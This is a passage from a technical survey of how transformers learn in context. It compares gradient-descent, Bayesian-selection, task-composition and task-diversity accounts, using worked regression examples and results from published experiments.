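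Least squares would instead divide by the average of xᵢ² in the prompt. For (1, 2) and (2, 3), the average of yᵢxᵢ is 4 and the average of xᵢ² is 2.5, which gives a slope of 1.6. The trained layer gives about the same slope if N was large and its training inputs had a variance of 2.5. If their variance was 1, it gives about 4. The layer's procedure therefore works for new rules but depends on the variance of its training inputs, which is stored in the weights. Because of the factor 1 + 2/N, a layer trained on prompts of 40 examples also gives a slope about 5% too low, however many examples the user supplies.

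Garg and colleagues' 12-layer transformer was less sensitive but had a similar weakness. With 40 examples, tripling the coefficients raised its error to 0.03, while tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58.

Plain gradient descent describes deeper networks less well. Von Oswald and colleagues found that transformers with two or five layers of linear attention outperformed gradient descent run for the same number of steps. A variant of gradient descent that rescales the inputs at each step, to correct for the curvature of the error, matched them closely. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method, which takes account of curvature as well as slope. In the experiments of Akyürek and colleagues, one-layer transformers came closest to a single gradient step, though not very close.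 Those with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and those with eight or more resembled least squares.

The softmax used in language models is a further complication. In von Oswald and colleagues' tests, one softmax layer with a single attention head (one set of queries, keys and values) did not match gradient descent. Adding a second head improved the match by largely canceling the distortion from softmax. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that softmax transformers may classify by kernel gradient descent, which works with similarities between inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

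### Ridge regression as a posterior mean

Defenders of the selection view can accept all these results and describe them as Bayesian selection from all possible linear rules. Ridge regression chooses the w that minimizes

sum over i of (yᵢ − w xᵢ)² + λw²

where the penalty λ pulls w towards zero. Now suppose that w has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ², and that each output has normal noise with variance σ². Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and taking the logarithm gives

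log P(w | examples) = constant − [sum over i of (yᵢ − w xᵢ)² + (σ²/τ²) w²] / (2σ²)

The expression in square brackets is the ridge formula with λ = σ²/τ², so the most probable w is the ridge solution. Because the expression is quadratic in w, the posterior is also a normal distribution, and its peak is its mean:

posterior mean = (sum of xᵢyᵢ) / (sum of xᵢ² + σ²/τ²)

For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), the sum of xᵢyᵢ is 2 + 6 = 8, and the sum of xᵢ² is 1 + 4 = 5. If both variances are 1, ridge regression gives 8/6, or 1.33. Least squares, which has no penalty, gives 8/5, or 1.6.

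The same calculation is also a comparison between hypotheses. A slope of 2 fits the examples slightly better than a slope of 1 (its squared errors sum to 1 instead of 2), so its likelihood is higher by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.6. The prior is higher for a slope of 1 by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5, because 1 is closer to zero. The posterior is therefore higher for 1 than for 2 by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Repeating this for every possible slope gives a bell curve centered on 1.33.

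The Bayesian reading also predicts that a trained network should use a ridge penalty λ equal to σ²/τ², the noise variance divided by the variance of the coefficients, whereas a standard learning algorithm could use any λ. Akyürek and colleagues varied both quantities, and in every case the ridge penalty that best matched their transformer was the one Bayes' rule requires. Without noise, this penalty goes to zero, and the transformer matched least squares. When there were too few examples to determine the coefficients, its predictions matched those of the smallest coefficients that fit, as expected from a prior centered on zero.

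These findings show that the networks' expectations come from their training tasks, but they don't show that "selection" is a better word than "learning". Bayes' rule specifies what the prediction should be, while gradient descent and ridge regression updated one example at a time are ways of calculating it, so a network can be doing both. Garg and colleagues ruled out only selection from the functions seen in training. The generalizing predictor, whose prior covers every linear function, passes their test.

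### Selecting a learning algorithm

The right penalty depends on the noise, which a model may not know in advance. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that a transformer can use the examples to choose between learning algorithms in two ways. The transformer can test the data before learning, for instance to check whether the outputs are categories or quantities, and then run classification or regression accordingly. It can also run several algorithms on some of the examples, compare their errors on the rest, and use the one that does best. The proofs replace softmax with a simpler function, but the experiments use standard transformers.

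Bai and colleagues trained a transformer on linear regression problems whose noise had a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5. Given 20 examples, it came close to the lowest possible error at both noise levels, which ridge regression with any single fixed penalty could not do. Transformers trained on only one noise level did well at that level and worse at the other.

The examples (1, 2) and (2, 3) give evidence about the noise level. They lie 0.4 above and 0.2 below the least-squares line through the origin. A miss of 0.4 is very unlikely if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. With a prior variance of 1 for the slope, Bayes' rule favors a standard deviation of 0.5 over 0.1 by about 3,000 to 1. The corresponding penalty is 0.25, which gives a slope of 8/5.25, or 1.52.

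The two views combine here, because the transformer selects from a short list of methods it acquired in training, and the selected method then fits a function the transformer has probably never seen. A Bayesian would describe both stages as inference, first about the noise and then about the coefficients, and would average over the noise levels instead of choosing one. The transformer adapts to noise because the amount of noise varied across its training tasks. Garg and colleagues' transformer, which was trained without noise, behaved much like least squares on noisy examples, although ridge regression would have been better.

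### Where Bayesian prediction and error minimization differ

To distinguish the Bayesian account from a particular learning algorithm, an experimenter needs tasks that violate the algorithm's assumptions. Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, construct such tasks with correlated noise. A hidden signal drifts over time, and each observation is the signal plus an error. Successive errors have a correlation above 0.9. A method that assumes independent errors treats ten high readings in a row as ten pieces of evidence that the signal is high, when they may mostly repeat one error. The ideal Bayesian predictor is given the process that generates the tasks, and it tracks the signal and the error separately.

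Zhang and Xing compare how far each method's error exceeds the lowest possible error after k observations. For large k, the excess is at most c₁/k for the Bayesian method and at least c₂/k for any method that minimizes squared error on the assumption of independent noise. Both bounds shrink at the same rate, but c₂ is larger, and the ratio c₂/c₁ grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. In their proof, the loss comes from a factor of 1/(1 − α²), where α is the correlation, and this factor is about 10 at α = 0.95.

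Their abstract presents this as an advantage over every method that minimizes error on the examples, but the theorem is narrower. A least-squares method that allowed for the correlation would avoid this penalty. The formula they use to represent gradient descent is also a weak baseline, since it is essentially an average of past observations, shrunk towards zero, that ignores their order. In their experiments, a one-layer state-space model (a network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a summary forward) approached the ideal predictor's error, while one layer of linear attention leveled off above it. These experiments cover only two small architectures, so they do not show whether a full transformer trained on such sequences would learn to allow for the correlation.

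The result is evidence against a fixed algorithm with the wrong assumptions, but not against the learning view in general, because training could produce a learning procedure with better assumptions. The views differ more sharply in their predictions about rules that were absent from training. A predictor limited to stored tasks settles on the stored task nearest to the new rule, while a general learning procedure should keep improving with more examples.

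### Doubts about gradient descent in language models

All the trained networks described so far were trained on prompts of the kind used to test them. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that results from such networks show what transformers can do, but not what a model trained on ordinary text does. They point out that in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an open language model, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero. The real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This makes the exact construction implausible for language models, though other weights might implement a similar procedure.

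Shen and colleagues also compared how in-context learning and gradient descent respond to the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. But LLaMA-7B's in-context predictions varied considerably when the researchers put eight news-classification examples into ten different orders. The predictions varied more than those of a model fine-tuned on the same examples (its weights adjusted by further training), even when the fine-tuning method was itself sensitive to order. This sensitivity is also a problem for the ideal Bayesian account, because Bayes' rule ignores order when the examples are independent given the task.

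A third comparison concerns how much each process gets out of a few examples. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the demonstrations and then tested it without them. In most settings it was less accurate than the original model with the demonstrations in its prompt. Fine-tuning needed many more examples to catch up:

| Dataset | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 8 examples | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 512 examples |
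|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 42% | 69% |
| CB (whether one text implies another) | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 49% | 75% |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 36% | 65% |

Shen and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may instead work by recognizing the task and drawing on existing knowledge of it, as the selection view holds. However, gradient descent could also operate on a small model encoded within the large one. They tested this by fine-tuning only the value weights of a single layer. The result didn't match in-context learning either, but they could not try every possible part of the network. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

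The main direct evidence for gradient descent in a language model came from Dai and colleagues, who reported that demonstrations change a model's internal activity in much the same way as fine-tuning does. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) found flaws in that comparison. One of its measures rescales the activity before comparing the changes, and as a result two unrelated random changes can score 0.25, where 1 means identical directions. Without the rescaling, the trained model scored between 0.04 and 0.17 on five datasets, while a model with random weights, which cannot learn in context, scored between 0.04 and 0.18. On a second measure, which compares changes in attention, the trained model scored higher than the random one on three of the five datasets.

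Deutch and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning adjusts an early layer using error signals from all the later ones, whereas in a single pass through the network, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. They designed a version of gradient descent that respects this limit by having each layer make its own prediction and learn from its own error. This version resembled in-context learning more closely, with the average score rising from 0.10 to 0.17 on the first measure and from 0.27 to 0.34 on the second, but these scores are still low. Their criticism applies to the claim that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the whole model. It does not affect the regression results, because there gradient descent acts on a small rule inside the network's activity, and each layer needs only the output of the layers before it.

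## The view that the model combines or adjusts tasks it already holds

The combination view has two versions. In one, the model chains stored tasks, so that each task's output becomes the next task's input. In the other, it starts with the stored tasks that best fit the examples and adjusts them to fit more closely.

### Building tasks from primitives

Li and colleagues call the chaining proposal *structured task selection*. They define a task as a pair of probability distributions, one over inputs and one over outputs given an input. To carry out task A and then task B, one adds up over every possible intermediate result m:

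P(output | input) = sum over all m of P_B(output | m) × P_A(m | input)

Suppose task A labels a film review "positive" or "negative", and task B replaces a word with its antonym. If A gives "positive" with probability 0.9, the chain of A followed by B gives "negative" with probability 0.9. *Primitive tasks* are the basic units of such chains. The hypothesis is that demonstrations can reliably identify a task if and only if it is a chain of primitives that each occurred in pretraining. The chain itself need not have occurred there.

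A few primitives can produce many tasks. For example, the primitives might be "add 1", "double" and "subtract 3", applied to the numbers 0 to 16, with results wrapping round after 16. Adding 1 and then doubling turns x into 2x + 2, while doubling first gives 2x + 1. The 27 possible three-step chains produce 21 different rules, none of which is among the original three.

### How ordinary text could produce this ability

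Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, trace composition in prompts to composition in language. For example, the relation between any country and its capital can appear in a list, a comparison or a story. They model a corpus with a grammar that builds a tree for each document. Each node is an operation, such as "find the capital" or "repeat this for several objects", and operations can pass objects to one another. The *description length* D of a task is the number of nodes in the tree that expresses it.

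The corpus of Xie and colleagues had a fixed number of concepts, whereas this grammar generates an open-ended set of tasks. A list of countries with their capitals is much more probable if one operation is being repeated than if the names are random, so an ideal predictor predicts that the pattern will continue.

Their main theorem concerns a predictor that completes n prompts, each with one more example than the last. Averaged over the choice of inputs, its total number of errors is at most a constant times

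Rₙ + D

where Rₙ, the *iteration complexity*, measures how much longer the description becomes when the operation is repeated n times.

The reasoning resembles that behind Zhang and colleagues' bound, in which the total loss is at most log(1/prior). Each node lowers a tree's prior by at most a fixed factor, e^ρ, so the loss is at most about ρ(Rₙ + D) nats. When the predictor's top answer is wrong, it gave the right one a probability of at most one half, which adds at least log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss. If ρ is 2, D is 5 and Rₙ is 1, the total loss is at most 12 nats, which allows at most 17 errors, whether the prompt has 20 examples or 2,000. For a task with twice the description length, the limit is 31 errors. These figures leave out constants for the separator between examples and the length of documents.

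The error rate goes to zero if Rₙ grows more slowly than n. Ordinary context-free grammars don't meet this condition because they cannot repeat an operation in the required way. Natural languages can repeat operations this way, as in "Ann ordered tea, Ben coffee and Cara juice".

Hahn and Goyal tested the theory with transformers of up to 85 million weights, in an artificial world of 30 objects and ten functions that map objects to objects. Networks trained on a corpus modeled on GINC, with five hidden Markov models, could not do the test tasks. Those trained on ready-made prompts learned only to evaluate single functions. Training on a corpus generated by short random programs worked best, giving near-perfect accuracy on the simplest tasks and above-chance accuracy on every group of tasks. Tasks with longer descriptions tended to need more examples, as the theorem predicts. In-context learning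 disappeared when the programs lacked loops or could not introduce new variables, but removing their if-then-else instructions did not visibly hurt performance.

The most direct test of recombination used two functions that never appeared in the same program. On tasks that related several visible objects through both functions, accuracy was only slightly lower than for familiar pairs. But even the largest network failed when it had to apply one function after the other and output only the final result. When the demonstrations also showed the intermediate result before the final one, even the smallest network succeeded.

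A second theorem accounts for this benefit of *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps. The error in each step depends on the description length of that step's function, not on that of the whole composition. However, the theorems apply to an ideal predictor, and the random programs repeat structure within a document far more than natural text does.

### Carrying out an unsupported task in steps

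*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* considers a target task whose prior is exactly zero, so that a Bayesian predictor can never select it. A plan can avoid the obstacle if each of its steps is a task with a prior above zero. The demonstrations then show every intermediate state, so N demonstrations of the whole task also contain N examples of each step. For a plan of K steps, the error is at most

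sum over steps k of [βₖ e^(−αₖN) + εₖ(N)]

Here αₖ is the rate at which demonstrations distinguish the right task for step k from its competitors, and βₖ covers influences that don't grow with N, such as that task's prior. εₖ(N) is the gap between the real model and the ideal predictor, which doesn't necessarily shrink with more demonstrations. If every step has a 1% error rate, a five-step plan fails at most 5% of the time, but a single step with a 40% error rate can ruin the result. The bound applies to a given plan and doesn't cover how the model finds one.

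In one experiment, small transformers trained on the rules "add 1", "double" and "subtract 3". Applying these rules in order gives the target, 2x − 1, which was never a training task. A control plan, also with three steps, reached the same target through "add 2", "double and subtract 2" and "subtract 3". Its first two steps were not training tasks either.

| Demonstrations | Error without a plan | Error with three trained steps | Error with two untrained steps |
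|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 46% | 88% |
| 4 | 97% | 7.2% | 88% |
| 16 | 96% | 1.6% | 90% |
| 64 | 97% | 0.8% | 90% |

Random guessing would give an error of 94%. Writing out intermediate states was therefore not enough, since the steps also had to be familiar. "Add 2" is "add 1" applied twice, so the control plan should also have worked if these networks had freely composed their primitives. They evidently selected one trained rule at a time, and the composition came from the plan.

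A second experiment tested Llama 3.2, a small open language model, on seven-digit addition. The model did better than when answering directly if it used a plan that splits off the last digit, so that 1,234,561 + 1,323,212 becomes (123,456 + 132,321) × 10 + (1 + 2). Another plan, which splits off the millions and requires intermediate seven-digit additions, often did worse than no plan. But the model had received 10,000 extra training examples for each operation in the successful plan and none for the other, so the comparison partly measures the effect of that extra training.

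Training can also teach a network to recombine steps itself. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks with T steps and D options at each step, or D^T tasks in all. Its main example is parity. Each task has a set of secret positions in a string of bits, and the output is 1 if an odd number of those positions contain a 1. The demonstrations give the running result after each secret position. With 7 secret positions out of 15, there are 6,435 tasks, and training on about 122 of them gave more than 95% accuracy on the rest. In a smaller version without the running results, accuracy on new tasks stayed close to chance however many tasks the network trained on.

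So few tasks can be enough because the training tasks only need to include each option at each step, not every combination of options. After n random training tasks, the probability that a given option has never occurred at a given step is below e^(−n/D). The expected number of option-step pairs that have never occurred is below D × T × e^(−n/D). This bound falls to 0.01 when n = D × log(100DT). For D = 15 and T = 7, this is 139 tasks, close to the number in the experiment.

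Abedsoltan and colleagues then withheld some tasks from training, using ten bits and three secret positions. When they removed every task in which bits 4 and 6 were both secret, the network still reached 96.2% accuracy on those tasks. But when they removed every task whose second secret position was bit 5, accuracy on the missing tasks was 45.6%, about chance. Bit 5 had appeared in other roles during training, but the network did not generalize to this one, so its primitives were narrower than a person would probably have guessed.

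Pretrained language models also have difficulty when the prompt does not make clear which skill belongs to which step. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave twelve open models examples of two operations, separately and combined. An asterisk meant "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign meant "swap the words", so "* Rich Humble #" should become "Proud Poor". Adding combined examples helped, but adding examples of the separate operations generally lowered accuracy on combined questions. The models often performed only one of the two operations, and did so more often when the prompt contained more examples of that operation. We would expect this if the models treated each example as evidence for a complete task rather than for part of one.

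Labeling each example with the step it illustrated raised Llama 2 70B's average accuracy from 80.8% to 87.2% and Mistral 8x7B's from 71.2% to 87.5%. The smallest Llama 2 model did not benefit. Liu and colleagues did not test the most powerful models then available, so the difficulty may be smaller in those models.

Combining tasks also cannot give a model a basic skill it lacks. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on composed tasks brought only modest gains on tasks that required new skills, such as computation in several dimensions.

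### Moving stored tasks towards the examples

Some new tasks are close variants of familiar ones. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, represent this with a prior made of several Gaussian clusters. Each task is a linear rule with noise, and each cluster has a central rule and its own typical inputs. After reading some examples, an ideal predictor still has a mixture of Gaussian clusters, but it has *re-weighted* them, giving more probability to those that better explain the inputs and outputs, and *shifted* each cluster's center towards a rule that fits the examples.

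For rules of the form y = wx, a cluster with its center at slope c shifts to

new center = (c + δ × sum of xᵢyᵢ) / (1 + δ × sum of xᵢ²)

where δ is the variance of slopes within the cluster divided by the variance of the noise. With c = 0, this is the ridge regression formula from before. Shifting is thus ridge regression that pulls the slope towards a familiar task and not towards zero. The predicted slope is the average of the new centers, weighted by the new cluster probabilities.

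If the clusters are narrow, δ is small and the centers move slowly, while the cluster probabilities can change exponentially fast. With few examples, the predictor mostly chooses between familiar groups of tasks, which Lin and Lee call *task retrieval*. As the number of examples grows, the shift in the centers becomes the main effect, which they call *task learning*, and both effects come from the same application of Bayes' rule.

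The difference in speed can make error rise before it falls. For example, suppose a common cluster has slopes near 1 and inputs around −1, and another, 50 times rarer, has slopes near −1 and inputs around 1. The prompt has a true slope of 1, but its inputs are around 1, as in the rare cluster. In the table, typical inputs have a standard deviation of 1, slopes have a standard deviation of 0.2 within each cluster, and the predictor expects noise with a standard deviation of 2 (so δ is 0.01), although the examples have no noise.

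| Examples | Probability of the rare cluster | Center of the rare cluster | Predicted slope (true slope 1) | Squared error of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | −1.00 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.29 | −0.96 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.54 | −0.92 | −0.04 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.97 | −0.82 | −0.77 | 3.12 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −0.67 | −0.67 | 2.78 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.16 |

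Each input provides more evidence for the rare cluster (2 nats on average) than its output provides against it (at most 1 nat). Within a few examples, the predictor therefore puts nearly all its weight on the rare cluster, which is the wrong one. The weight never returns to the right cluster, and the predictions recover only because the wrong cluster's center moves.

Lin and Lee prove that this "early ascent" occurs whenever the clusters are narrow enough and the most misleading cluster predicts worse than the model does with no examples. In their simulation, the wrong cluster dominated up to 32 examples, after which the error fell. They suggest that this explains GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, where accuracy was 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with many. Xie and colleagues attributed similar dips to the unfamiliar format of prompts, and the LAMBADA figures are consistent with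 both explanations. A clearer case of misleading inputs is a translation prompt that paired "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, then gave GPT-3.5 the same question about a banana. The model replied in Korean that bananas are yellow, apparently because the input looked like a question to answer.

A familiar prior can also make predictions worse. In *Understanding In-Context Learning via Synthetic and Controllable Datasets*, Lin (2025) ran simulations with six input variables and found that the Bayesian predictor did better than ridge regression with few examples but worse from about six examples onwards. A likely reason is that the Bayesian predictor allowed for noise, but the examples had none.

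The theory also predicts that examples with systematically wrong answers will at first help the model retrieve the familiar task and later draw it away from that task. Lin and Lee tested this by giving GPT-4 sums in which every answer was one too high.

| Examples | Answers equal to a + b | Answers equal to a + b + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% |
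| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% |

The order of events matches the prediction, but it would also follow from structured task selection, because "add the numbers, then add one" is a chain of two familiar tasks with a longer description than plain addition. Moreover, the model of Gaussian clusters was worked out for linear rules, and applying it to GPT-4 is an analogy.

### Whether any result could count against these views

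Given enough primitives, a chain can connect almost anything. Li and colleagues illustrate this by repeatedly replacing a word with a synonym. "Company" leads to "firm", and "firm" to "adamant". Repeated steps like these lead from "positive" to "tang". They suggest that a model could learn seemingly arbitrary labels in this way. But if synonym chains connect nearly every word to nearly every other, a model's success with an arbitrary label is no evidence for composition, because composition could have reached almost any label. Li and colleagues concede that their formalization is incomplete and "a bit more vibes-based than we would have liked".

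The extreme case of Hahn and Goyal's theory is a grammar that can express any computer program. Description length then becomes *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces something, and every computable rule has a prior probability above zero. Success on a new task could never refute this version of the theory, but it still limits how quickly a model can learn the task. Only a few tasks can have short descriptions, so most need many examples. A model that learned tasks with long descriptions as quickly as tasks with short ones would contradict the theory, provided the primitives, and hence the description lengths, were fixed beforehand.

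Small experiments can test this view. On the numbers 0 to 16, with arithmetic modulo 17, chains of "add 1", "double" and "subtract 3" of any length produce only 136 of the roughly 8 × 10²⁰ possible rules. These include "multiply by 4" but not "multiply by 3" or "square". If a network trained on such chains learned to multiply by 3 from examples as easily as by 4, it would have to be doing more than composing these primitives. The parity experiment with bit 5 was a test of this kind, and the network failed where it was expected to, given a gap in its primitives.

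The adjustment view has a similar weakness. A Gaussian cluster gives some probability to every slope, so this view too has to be judged by how fast the model learns. Lin and Lee calculate that, for the same number of examples, the error is larger on tasks far from every cluster center. It would therefore count against the view if a model learned near and distant tasks equally fast.

Nobody has a list of the primitives or cluster centers for large language models. Li and colleagues instead check whether a model that learns a relabeling well on its own also learns it well as part of a longer task, and they find a modest correlation. This is weaker evidence than the tests on small networks, because labels that are hard to handle would lower performance on both the relabeling and the longer task.

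## How the variety of training tasks decides between stored tasks and general rules

With a small network, experimenters can choose exactly which tasks appear in training. They usually draw a fixed number of tasks at random from a broad distribution, such as all linear rules with normally distributed coefficients, and train a transformer from scratch on prompts that use only those tasks. Every prompt has new inputs and noise, but the tasks repeat. The experimenters then test the network on new tasks from the same distribution and check whether its predictions are closer to those of the memorizing or the generalizing predictor.

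### The two predictors on the same examples

As formulas, the two predictors are:

memorizing prediction = sum over training tasks d of P(output | d) × P(d | prompt)

generalizing prediction = integral over all possible tasks w of P(output | w) × P(w | prompt)

For rules of the form y = wx, each predictor multiplies the new input by an estimated slope. Let Eₐ be the sum of squared errors that slope a makes on the examples, and σ² the variance of the noise. If all training slopes were equally common, the memorizing predictor's estimate is

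slope = [sum over training slopes a of a × e^(−Eₐ/2σ²)] / [sum over training slopes a of e^(−Eₐ/2σ²)]

With a normal prior over slopes, the generalizing predictor is ridge regression. It gave a slope of 1.33 for the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3) when the prior and the noise both had a variance of 1. If training contained only the slopes 1 and 2, in equal parts, their total squared errors of 2 and 1 on these examples would give them weights of e^−1 and e^−0.5, or 38% and 62% after rescaling. The memorizing predictor's estimate would therefore be 0.38 × 1 + 0.62 × 2, or 1.62.

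Now suppose the true slope is 1.6, and further examples follow the same pattern as these two, whose least-squares slope is also 1.6.

| Examples | Memorizing predictor's slope | Generalizing predictor's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.62 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 1.92 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.99 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.59 |

With two examples, the memorizing predictor is closer to the truth, because its prior excludes slopes near zero. But it then puts almost all its probability on slope 2, the nearest slope it has, and for an input of 5 it will keep predicting 10 instead of 8.

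As with the thousand urns, closely spaced training slopes would remove the contrast, but rules with many coefficients have too many possible combinations to cover this way. Even a coarse grid of ten values for each of eight coefficients has 100 million points, so a network trained on a few thousand tasks cannot do well on new ones by using the nearest stored task.

### The number of tasks at which behavior changes

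Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, ran this experiment with eight coefficients and up to 16 examples per prompt. They trained their main transformer, which had eight layers, on 128 million prompts regardless of the number of tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorizing predictor, with near-perfect results on the training tasks and poor ones on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it moved towards ridge regression, and it needed far fewer tasks to do so than the memorizing predictor did. At 32,768 tasks, it was as accurate as ridge regression on new tasks, while the memorizing predictor was still far worse. Each training task had appeared in about 3,900 prompts, so the transformer had plenty of opportunity to learn the tasks individually.

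To locate the change more precisely, Raventós and colleagues increased the number of prompts per task while keeping the tasks the same. This favored memorization up to a point between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, which they call the *task diversity threshold*. Beyond it, more prompts per task brought the network closer to ridge regression, although one would expect them to favor memorization there too. A smaller transformer with four layers had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

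Above the threshold, the network generalizes even though memorizing would give it the lowest possible error on the training tasks, which is the error it was trained to minimize. Raventós and colleagues gave the memorizing predictor a blurred prior, choosing the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still outperformed it. This suggests that the network does not generalize merely because it stores the tasks imprecisely, with each one blurring into its neighbors.

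The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, even though the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. Adding layers or widening the small transformer raised the threshold, while widening the main one had no effect.

The number of tasks is only a rough measure of their variety. A model can't learn to estimate the second input's coefficient from a thousand rules that all ignore that input. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, 2026) therefore measures diversity by how many separate directions the groups of training tasks cover together. In a mathematical model with linear attention, greater diversity in this sense speeds up training and improves generalization.

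Variety can also come from relabeling. In *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) trained transformers to predict Markov chains with 30 states, using between 1 and 10,000 chains. Large networks memorized when there were few chains and generalized when there were many, while the narrowest networks did neither. A network trained on a single chain normally memorized it. But when the researchers randomly shuffled the names of the states for every sequence, a network trained on one chain generalized about as well as one trained on an unlimited supply. Thirty states can be renamed in 30! ways, so shuffling turned the single chain into an enormous number of tasks.

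### A trade-off between loss and complexity

In these experiments, networks sometimes learn the generalizing predictor even though the memorizing one has a lower training loss. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* proposes that this happens because training favors simple solutions, and the generalizing predictor is usually simpler. Ridge regression is a short formula, whereas the memorizing predictor needs a table of every training task.

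The paper covers three settings, each with 4 to 4,096 training tasks. In the first, the network predicts the next ball drawn from an urn, given the earlier draws. The second is linear regression. In the third, the network must label a noisy copy of one of the labeled items in its prompt. Here the generalizing predictor copies the label of the most similar items in the prompt, while the memorizing predictor ignores the prompt and uses the label learned in training.

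The theory applies Bayes' rule to the predictors themselves. It treats training as the accumulation of evidence for one predictor over the other, starting from a prior that penalizes complexity:

log [P(memorizing) / P(generalizing)] = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔC

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. ΔC is how much more complex the memorizing predictor is. Each predictor's complexity is estimated by compressing its code and data with standard file-compression programs and raising the compressed size to a power β. The exponent α accounts for networks learning less from each additional step. The theory predicts that the network's output is an average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by these probabilities.

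The researchers fitted only α, β and γ to the network's behavior, using 80% of the combinations of number of tasks and training time and keeping the rest for testing. They repeated this for 72 combinations of setting, network width, prompt length and task size. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions for linear regression. Its agreement with the networks was 0.92 for classification, and the rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns.

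That is a close fit for three parameters, but the measure of complexity is crude. A file's compressed size does not necessarily reflect how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement. In three of the classification conditions, the researchers had to multiply the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five to get a good fit. They also fitted the formula only to prompts from training tasks, so its accuracy on new tasks is unknown.

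### Why generalization can disappear with more training

In the formula, the penalty for complexity stays fixed while the evidence from the training data grows, so a network can generalize at first and memorize later. Researchers call this *transient* generalization. In an invented example, α is 0.5, γ × ΔL is 0.1 and ΔC is 30. After 10,000 steps, the log odds are 0.1 × 100 − 30, or −20, which strongly favors generalization. They reach zero at 90,000 steps and +10 at 160,000, when the network should have memorized its tasks and lost most of its ability on new ones.

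More tasks delay the switch because they lengthen the table of tasks and bring the two predictors' losses closer together. If doubling the number of tasks doubled ΔC and halved ΔL, the switch would move from 90,000 steps to 1.44 million, sixteen times as many. The urn experiments confirmed that the delay grows faster than the number of tasks. Wider networks switched earlier, which the fitted formula represents as a smaller penalty for complexity.

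On this account, the task diversity threshold may only be the point at which the switch to memorization takes longer than anyone has trained the network. Raventós and colleagues had argued against this. Their small transformers first approached ridge regression, the generalizing predictor, and then moved away from it when task diversity was below the threshold, but kept approaching it above the threshold, even when training was four times as long. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* replies that networks above the threshold approach both predictors at once, and the memorizing one faster. Suppose the two predictors are 0.10 apart, and a network's distance falls from 0.05 to 0.04 for the generalizing predictor and from 0.12 to 0.08 for the memorizing one. The network is still getting closer to the generalizing predictor, but its position relative to the two has moved towards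 the memorizing one. The prediction that such a network would eventually turn away from ridge regression is an extrapolation, and the formula for the delay allows it to become infinite if the two predictors' losses become equal.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a competing explanation that doesn't require a preference for simpler predictors. It argues that training moves the network toward the memorizing solution from the start, and that a rough version of that solution happens to resemble the generalizing one. The rough version captures only broad statistics of the training tasks. For example, the mean and variance of a few hundred random slopes are close to those of the distribution they came from, so a predictor that used only these two numbers would behave much like ridge regression. On this account, the network generalizes while it still underfits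 the training tasks, and further training adds details of individual tasks that improve its predictions on those tasks and worsen them on others.

In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) solve the training equations exactly for one layer of linear attention. The weights approach their final values exponentially along each independent direction in weight space, at a rate that depends on the curvature of the training error in that direction. The error on new tasks falls throughout training when there are many training tasks, but eventually rises again when there are few. Transient generalization therefore occurs even in this simple model, which has no separate competing circuits.

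The loss of generalization is also partly reversible. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) took a three-block transformer that had overfitted its regression tasks and kept only the components of its weights that most affect its outputs. Some of the general procedure had evidently survived in the weights, because the edited network regained about half the performance on new tasks that it had lost since its earlier best. Its performance on the memorized tasks fell.

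### Four phases in networks trained on Markov chains

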